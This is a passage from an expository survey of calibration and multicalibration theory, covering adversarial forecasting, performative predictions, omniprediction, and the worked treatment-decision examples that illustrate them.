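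This trick fails with the three groups, which contain the days when the forecast is well above the true probability, well below it, or close to it. The 200 dishonest forecasts create an error of about 20 in the group of forecasts that are too high. If the agent mostly forecasts honestly, chance errors build up in the group of honest forecasts instead. Over a million days with probabilities 0.01 apart, that group's error is about 2,700 on average, which is of order T^(2/3). Forecasting the true probabilities would also produce this error, so it comes from chance rather than the agent's ignorance.

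Plain calibration has no such groups, so cancellation can help. For decades the best known method had an error of order T^(2/3). In 2025, Yuval Dagan and colleagues improved the exponent very slightly and proved that no method can achieve an error below about T^0.544. The improved exponent and the new lower bound for multicalibration together show that multicalibration against an opponent is strictly harder than calibration.

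The gap depends on how many groups there are and whether membership depends on the forecast. If the number of groups is fixed and membership depends only on the record, the agent can run a separate copy of a calibration method for each combination of memberships (four copies for two groups), and the rate stays the same as for plain calibration. This fails when membership depends on the forecast, because the agent would need the forecast to know which copy should make it. It also fails when the number of groups grows with T, because each new group doubles the number of copies. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* proves that the rate of T^(2/3) is unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors, once the number of groups grows like the cube of log T, even if no group depends on the forecast. The best rate for smaller classes that still grow with T is unknown.

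The table compares these results with those for a fixed population. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors and assumes that the number of groups for multicalibration grows as a fixed power of 1/ε.

| Requirement | Outcomes needed in a fixed population | Days needed against an opponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration alone | 1/ε² | Between 1/ε^2.19 and slightly less than 1/ε³ |
| Multicalibration | 1/ε³ | 1/ε³ |

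An opponent therefore makes calibration harder, but it doesn't change the rate for multicalibration, as long as the opponent can't see the coin toss.

### Forecasts that change what happens

Forecasts often change outcomes even when nobody is trying to make the forecasts wrong. If a school gives extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below some threshold, the predictions change those students' chances. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people's reactions to a public forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that correct public forecasts can exist, but they didn't show how to find one efficiently.

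Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives an efficient method for forecasting outcomes that the forecast itself can affect. He assumes that the announced forecast can affect the outcome in any way, including sudden jumps at a threshold, but doesn't affect the record. The agent runs an online method for n rounds on real cases, announcing each forecast and observing the outcome that follows. Each round produces one predictor. For each new case, the final predictor picks one of these n predictors at random and uses its forecast. If the online method passes a class of tests against every opponent, the final predictor passes them too, up to a small sampling error, because an opponent could have produced whatever response the forecasts provoke.

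For a finite list of tests that vary continuously with the forecast, the average error is at most about √(N/n) plus the sampling error, where N is the number of tests and n is the number of rounds. With 1,000 tests and 10 million rounds, this bound is about 0.014 with 99% confidence. The opponent may react to the forecast, so the forecaster can't rely on hiding a coin toss, and the guarantee depends on the tests being continuous.

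Perdomo also shows that passing the tests can have very little value. In his example there are no records, and the event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and with probability p − 0.01 if it is higher. Every forecast is therefore off by 0.01. But an agent that chooses at random between 0.5 and a number very slightly above it passes every continuous test almost perfectly. A bettor who can tell the two prices apart gains only about 0.01 per ticket, but could double their capital about every 3,500 rounds by compounding those gains.

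The agent's forecasts are still nearly worthless. The event happens about half the time, and the average squared error is about 0.25. If the agent always announced 0, the event would happen only 1% of the time and the squared error would be 0.01. Always announcing 1 would be just as good. Forecasts close to 0.5 have the largest squared error of any the agent could make.

The agent cannot learn from its own data that announcing 0 is better. Someone has to announce 0 and see what happens. On the outcomes that follow the agent's forecasts, a rival that always predicted 0 would have a squared error of about 0.5, twice the agent's. Perdomo proves a general result for yes-or-no events: if a predictor passes tests built from a class of rivals, no rival in the class does noticeably better on the data that the predictor generates. He calls such a predictor performatively stable, and distinguishes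 it from one that would do best if we judged each rival on the outcomes that its own forecasts would cause.

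## What the guarantee is worth in decisions

In Perdomo's example, an agent passes every test with forecasts that are nearly worthless, because the forecasts change the events. But when the events don't depend on what the agent announces or does, an agent that passes the tests can act as if its predictions were the true rates and do nearly as well as the best rule in a class of decision rules.

### One predictor for many decisions

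A learning program usually minimises one loss function, which measures how bad each action is under each outcome. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Omnipredictors* that the loss is often unknown at the time of learning, or differs between users. A prediction that someone has an infectious disease might be used to decide whether they may go for a walk or work in a nursing home, and a mistake does far more harm in the second case. A rule learned for one loss may be useless for another. In one of their examples, a quantity is 0 with probability 0.4 and otherwise equally likely to be anywhere between 0.8 and 1. The best guess is 0.54 under squared error and about 0.83 under absolute error, and neither number determines the other.

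Let ℓ(a, y) be the loss from action a when the outcome is y, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For each price v, let k(v) be the action with the lowest average loss if the event had probability v. Finding k(v) takes no data, only the loss function. A predictor p is an omnipredictor for a class of losses and a class C of decision rules if, for every loss ℓ in the first class and every rule c in the second,

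E[ℓ(k(p(x)), y)] ≤ E[ℓ(c(x), y)] + ε.

The rival rule c may be the best one for that particular loss, while the predictor stays the same for all of them. The true rates satisfy the condition with ε = 0. Gopalan and colleagues prove that any predictor that is multicalibrated on C satisfies it approximately for all convex losses that don't change too sharply with the action. (A loss is convex if a compromise between two actions never costs more than the average of their costs.)

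### A treatment decision

Suppose each of 1,000 patients may have an infection, and a laboratory will later establish who had it. Treating a patient carries a loss of 0.3 and prevents all harm from the infection, while leaving an infected patient untreated carries a loss of 1. If the probability of infection is v, the expected loss from not treating is v, so treating is better when v is above 0.3.

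Half of the patients have a fever. Of these, 60% are infected, compared with 10% of the others. One predictor gives 0.6 to patients with a fever and 0.1 to the rest. Another gives everyone the overall rate, 0.35. Both are calibrated, but only the first passes tests that use fever status. The table shows the total loss for each rule based on fever, first as estimated from each predictor and then as the actual average.

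| Rule | Estimate from 0.35 for everyone | Estimate from 0.6 and 0.1 | Real loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat everyone | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Treat patients with a fever | 325 | 200 | 200 |
| Treat patients without a fever | 325 | 450 | 450 |
| Treat no one | 350 | 350 | 350 |

An agent that uses the second predictor treats everyone and loses 300. It predicts this loss correctly but overestimates the loss from treating only patients with a fever, so it never finds out that this rule is better. An agent that uses the first predictor treats only patients with a fever and loses 200.

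The same predictions can be used to decide on other treatments. If the treatment costs less than 0.1 or more than 0.6, both agents make the same decisions. Between these costs, the agent with the single price does worse, and the difference is largest, at 125, when the treatment costs 0.35.

The first predictor needn't be close to the true rates. Suppose half of the patients with a fever are certainly infected and the other half have a 0.2 probability of infection, but telling them apart would take too much computation. Someone who could do it would treat only the 250 certain cases and lose 175 in total: 75 for treatment, 50 for the other patients with a fever, and 50 for those without. The agent loses 200, which is 25 more, but no rule based only on fever can do better.

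### Why passing the tests is enough

The original proof that multicalibration gives omniprediction works only for convex losses and is rather indirect. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* gives a shorter one that compares the real outcome y with an outcome ỹ simulated from the predictor. It needs two conditions, each within a tolerance of ε. Under decision OI, the agent's own average loss is the same for real and simulated outcomes. Under hypothesis OI, so is the average loss of every rival rule in C. Then

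E[ℓ(k(p(x)), y)] ≤ E[ℓ(k(p(x)), ỹ)] + ε ≤ E[ℓ(c(x), ỹ)] + ε ≤ E[ℓ(c(x), y)] + 2ε.

The first step uses decision OI and the last uses hypothesis OI. The middle step holds because p(x) is the true rate for the simulated outcomes, so k(p(x)) is by definition the best action.

Coherence provides the middle step. The desert forecaster, who gives rain a 0.9 chance every day, also chooses the best action under its own model. If carrying an umbrella has a loss of 0.3 and getting wet has a loss of 1, it carries one every day and loses 109.5 in a year, whereas someone who never carried one would have lost 5. It reasons correctly from its beliefs to its action, but nothing connects its beliefs to the desert. The other two steps supply that connection, and they require the predictions to pass tests against outcomes.

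Like every distinguisher, each of these tests corresponds to a bettor. When a rule takes action a, the bettor's stake is Δ(a) = ℓ(a, 1) − ℓ(a, 0), which is how much more someone who took that action loses if the event happens. In the treatment example, the stake is 0 for a treated patient and 1 for an untreated one, so a rule's bettor buys a ticket on every patient the rule leaves untreated. Against the predictor that gives everyone 0.35, the bettor for "treat patients with a fever" buys tickets on the 500 patients without one for 175 and collects about 50. The bettor's loss of 125 equals the error in the agent's estimate, which was 325 instead of 200.

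Passing these tests is sufficient for omniprediction but not necessary. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* gives a multicalibrated predictor that is an omnipredictor for a certain convex loss, although simulated and real outcomes give very different losses. An agent can therefore choose well while badly misjudging how well the alternatives would have done.

### Calibrated multiaccuracy

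Calibrated multiaccuracy is enough for the treatment decision, so full multicalibration is not needed. Multiaccuracy makes the average prediction accurate among the patients each rival rule leaves untreated, and overall calibration does the same among the patients the agent leaves untreated.

The same argument covers every bounded loss if the rules in C give only yes-or-no answers. Then Δ(c(x)) takes only two values, so it equals a constant plus a multiple of c(x), and passing the tests for c and for the constant is enough. When rules can output any number, calibrated multiaccuracy still covers the squared loss, the logistic loss and others of the same family, because for these Δ(t) = −t, so the stake is −c(x). For other losses, the predictions must also pass tests built from functions of the rules, and finding failures among those tests may be much harder.

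Neither calibration nor multiaccuracy is enough alone. The predictor that gave everyone 0.35 was calibrated but not multiaccurate. The predictor that gave 1 to a random half of a population and 0 to the rest, although every true rate was 0.5, was multiaccurate but not calibrated. An agent that relies on the second predictor treats half of the patients and expects to lose 0.15 per patient, but loses 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40. It would lose only 0.30 by treating everyone. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and Kanade, 2025) proves a general version of this weakness. Even if some rule in the class is right 75% of the time, there is no general way to convert a multiaccurate predictor's outputs into answers that beat guessing. Adding calibration over the whole population restores much of the power of multicalibration.

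Calibrated multiaccuracy can take far less computation than multicalibration. An algorithm for it alternates between repairing groups and recalibrating the whole population, and both steps bring the predictions closer to the true rates. If τ is the correlation that the weak learner guarantees and α is the tolerance, the known bounds in 2022 were of order 1/τ² calls to the learner for calibrated multiaccuracy and 1/(α²τ⁴) for multicalibration. With both at 0.1, that is 100 calls against a million, ignoring constants. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* reports preliminary experiments in which a calibrated multiaccurate predictor always matched, and sometimes beat, the best linear predictor trained for each loss.

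Even calibration is more than an agent needs. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) uses the fact that any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1 corresponds to a proper scoring rule, a way of scoring forecasts that rewards stating the true probability. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, combine this with the fact that proper scoring rules can be built from thresholds, and show that decision OI for all bounded losses is equivalent to passing one simple family of tests. For each threshold, a bettor buys a ticket on every case priced below it and sells one on every case priced above it. A guarantee that covers the treat-or-not decision at every possible cost therefore also covers every decision with bounded losses.

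These weaker tests also need less data. The method in the 2022 paper needed on the order of 1/ε¹⁰ outcomes, which is 10²⁰ for a tolerance of 0.01. For a very broad class of losses, Okoroafor and colleagues reduce this to nearly the number needed to learn the best rule for a single loss, which grows as 1/ε². Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, prove that multicalibration is strictly harder, so an agent that only wants good decisions uses more data than it needs if it aims for multicalibration. The predictor that Okoroafor and colleagues learn is randomised, but Noarov and Roth apply their method for fixing the coin tosses to the threshold tests and obtain a deterministic omnipredictor.

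### A different rule at every price

Omniprediction compares the agent with one rival rule at a time, each applied to every case. A stronger rival could use a different rule for each value the agent predicts. In *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration*, Gopalan, Kim and Reingold ask when an agent can do about as well as this stronger rival.

They give an example with four equally common kinds of case, which we can adapt to a treatment decision. The infection rate is 0 for patients with neither symptom, 1/4 for those with symptom A alone, 1 for those with symptom B alone and 3/4 for those with both. A predictor assigns 1/8 to patients without B and 7/8 to patients with B. It is calibrated, and its average prediction is correct among patients with A and among patients with B. Suppose each treatment adds a loss of 0.2 and each untreated infection a loss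 of 1. An agent using the predictor treats everyone with B and loses 0.1625 per patient on average, and no rule based on a single symptom does better. A rival who also treats the patients with A who were assigned 1/8 loses only 0.15. A multicalibration audit would detect the predictor's error, because those additional patients are infected a quarter of the time.

Swap agnostic learning requires that no rival of this kind does noticeably better for a given loss. Swap omniprediction requires it for a whole class of losses and even lets the rival choose a different loss at each price. Swap multicalibration uses the stricter error that lets a bettor choose a different group at each price. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold prove that three conditions are equivalent, except that the tolerance may worsen from 0.01 to about 0.1 in passing between them:

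1. The predictor is swap multicalibrated.
2. It is a swap omnipredictor for all well-behaved convex losses.
3. It is a swap agnostic learner for the squared loss alone.

The proof that the third condition implies the first applies the repair algorithm's argument at each price separately. A rival could make such a repair at every price, so if no rival gains much, few prices can need one.

The repair algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues produces swap multicalibrated predictors, and so does rounding the prices of any multicalibrated predictor, with some loss of tolerance. Multicalibration is thus more than an agent needs to match any fixed rule, and essentially what it needs if rivals may react to its prices. It is a demanding form of consistency between belief and action, in which the agent, at a typical price, can gain almost nothing by replacing that price with the answer of any rule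 in the class.

### Decisions in sequence

An agent that faces an opponent over many days measures its decisions by regret, the amount more it would have gained by acting differently. *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023) brought omniprediction to this setting, and *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) extends it to outcomes with more than two values. Okoroafor and colleagues' algorithm has a total regret of about √(T · log|C|) over T days, again nearly the same as for a single loss. With a million days and 1,000 rules in C, the regret is about 2,600, ignoring factors logarithmic in T, compared with a multicalibration error on the order of 10,000.

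Regret can be smaller because errors need to cancel only over days with the same action, and there are far fewer actions than prices. Suppose the agent decides each day whether to treat one patient, where treatment costs 0.3 and an untreated infection costs 1. Suppose also that its forecast errors on the n days when it doesn't treat add up to at most 1,000. Every forecast on those days was at most 0.3, so at most 0.3n + 1,000 of the patients were infected. Treating all of them would have cost 0.3n, so the agent could have saved at most 1,000. The same argument covers the days when it did treat.

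*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) explains what such a bound leaves out. The agent couldn't have gained by replacing one action with another every time it took it, but it might have gained by using its forecasts differently. For example, suppose half of the patients receive a forecast of 0.1 and have an infection rate of 0.35, while the other half receive 0.25 and are never infected. The agent treats no one, and its average forecast of 0.175 matches the overall infection rate. The average loss per patient is 0.175 if no one is treated and 0.3 if everyone is, so the agent has no regret. Treating only the patients with the lower forecast would have reduced the loss to 0.15. Full calibration rules this out because it requires each forecast to match the infection rate among the patients who receive it.

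Budgets and quotas also link many decisions, so taking the best action each day may be a bad plan. Bechavod, Lu and Roth (2025), in *Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints*, let many agents use the same forecasts, each with its own payoffs and limits. An agent drops any action that it has seen break one of its limits, then takes the best remaining action according to the day's forecast. Over T days, its regret grows only as about √T, and its total violation of any limit stays within a bound that depends on the number of actions but not on T.

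The comparison behind this result is less demanding than it sounds, because it includes only actions that would have respected the limit every day. An action that overspends one day in ten but stays within budget on average doesn't count. Earlier work had shown that no method can always match the best action that meets the limit on average against an opponent. Waiting longer before dropping actions allows a comparison with actions that respect the limits in expectation each day, but then the violations can also grow as about √T. *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (2025) proposes a simpler rule with no memory, under which agents discard the actions that would break a limit according to today's forecast.

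### Stakes and rules outside the guarantee

A rule just outside the class can beat the agent. Suppose patients have three symptoms, each independently present with probability 0.5, and are infected exactly when they have one or all three. Half of the patients with any given symptom are infected, so a constant prediction of 0.5 is multicalibrated on the single symptoms and their weighted sums. If treatment incurs a loss of 0.5 and an untreated infection a loss of 1, the agent loses 0.5 per patient on average whatever it does. But three quarters of the patients with at most one symptom are infected, compared with one quarter of the rest. Treating only patients with at most one symptom reduces the average loss to 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. This rule compares the number of symptoms, a weighted sum, with a threshold. Gopalan and colleagues have shown that an agent multicalibrated on a class can do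 worse than thresholds of the class's members. When the loss isn't convex, it can also do worse than the members themselves.

If the class contains every efficient rule, a bounded agent can make little use of anything outside it. The agent with the two hidden bits was certain to lose 1/4 per case to a bettor who knew one of them, but no efficient decision rule would have done noticeably better when offered the same tickets at the same prices.

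Rare cases with high stakes are a more practical problem. The guarantee applies to losses between 0 and 1, and the excess loss it allows grows in proportion when losses are larger. If an untreated infection has a loss of 1,000 and treatment has a loss of 1, a tolerance of 0.01 for each of the two conditions allows the agent to lose 20 more per patient than the best rule. Treating everyone loses only 1 per patient, so the guarantee is useless in this case. Reducing the excess to 0.1 requires a tolerance of 0.00005, and the number of outcomes needed is then about 400 million times the logarithm of the number of tests. *Panprediction* (2025) requires decision OI and hypothesis OI within each group, which protects small groups better, but the agent still needs enough outcomes from each group. Coherence doesn't help, because a coherent agent may assign a probability of 0 to a rare infection.

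Decisions that depend on several quantities at once also require a lot of data. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) gives an algorithm for outcomes made up of d numbers, and the amount of data it needs grows as 1/ε^(4d+2), ignoring other factors. At ε = 0.1, this term is 10⁶ for one number and 10¹⁴ for three. When the loss is a weighted sum of the numbers, predicting each one separately is enough, but in general the agent must know how they vary together.

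Finally, the infection was present or absent before the agent chose, but treatment affects recovery. To predict recovery, the agent needs a prediction for each action it might take. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) defines omnipredictors for such cases and points out that the losses may conflict, since one user may want the event to happen and another may want to prevent it. As in Perdomo's example, the agent's own records may not show what a different choice would have caused.
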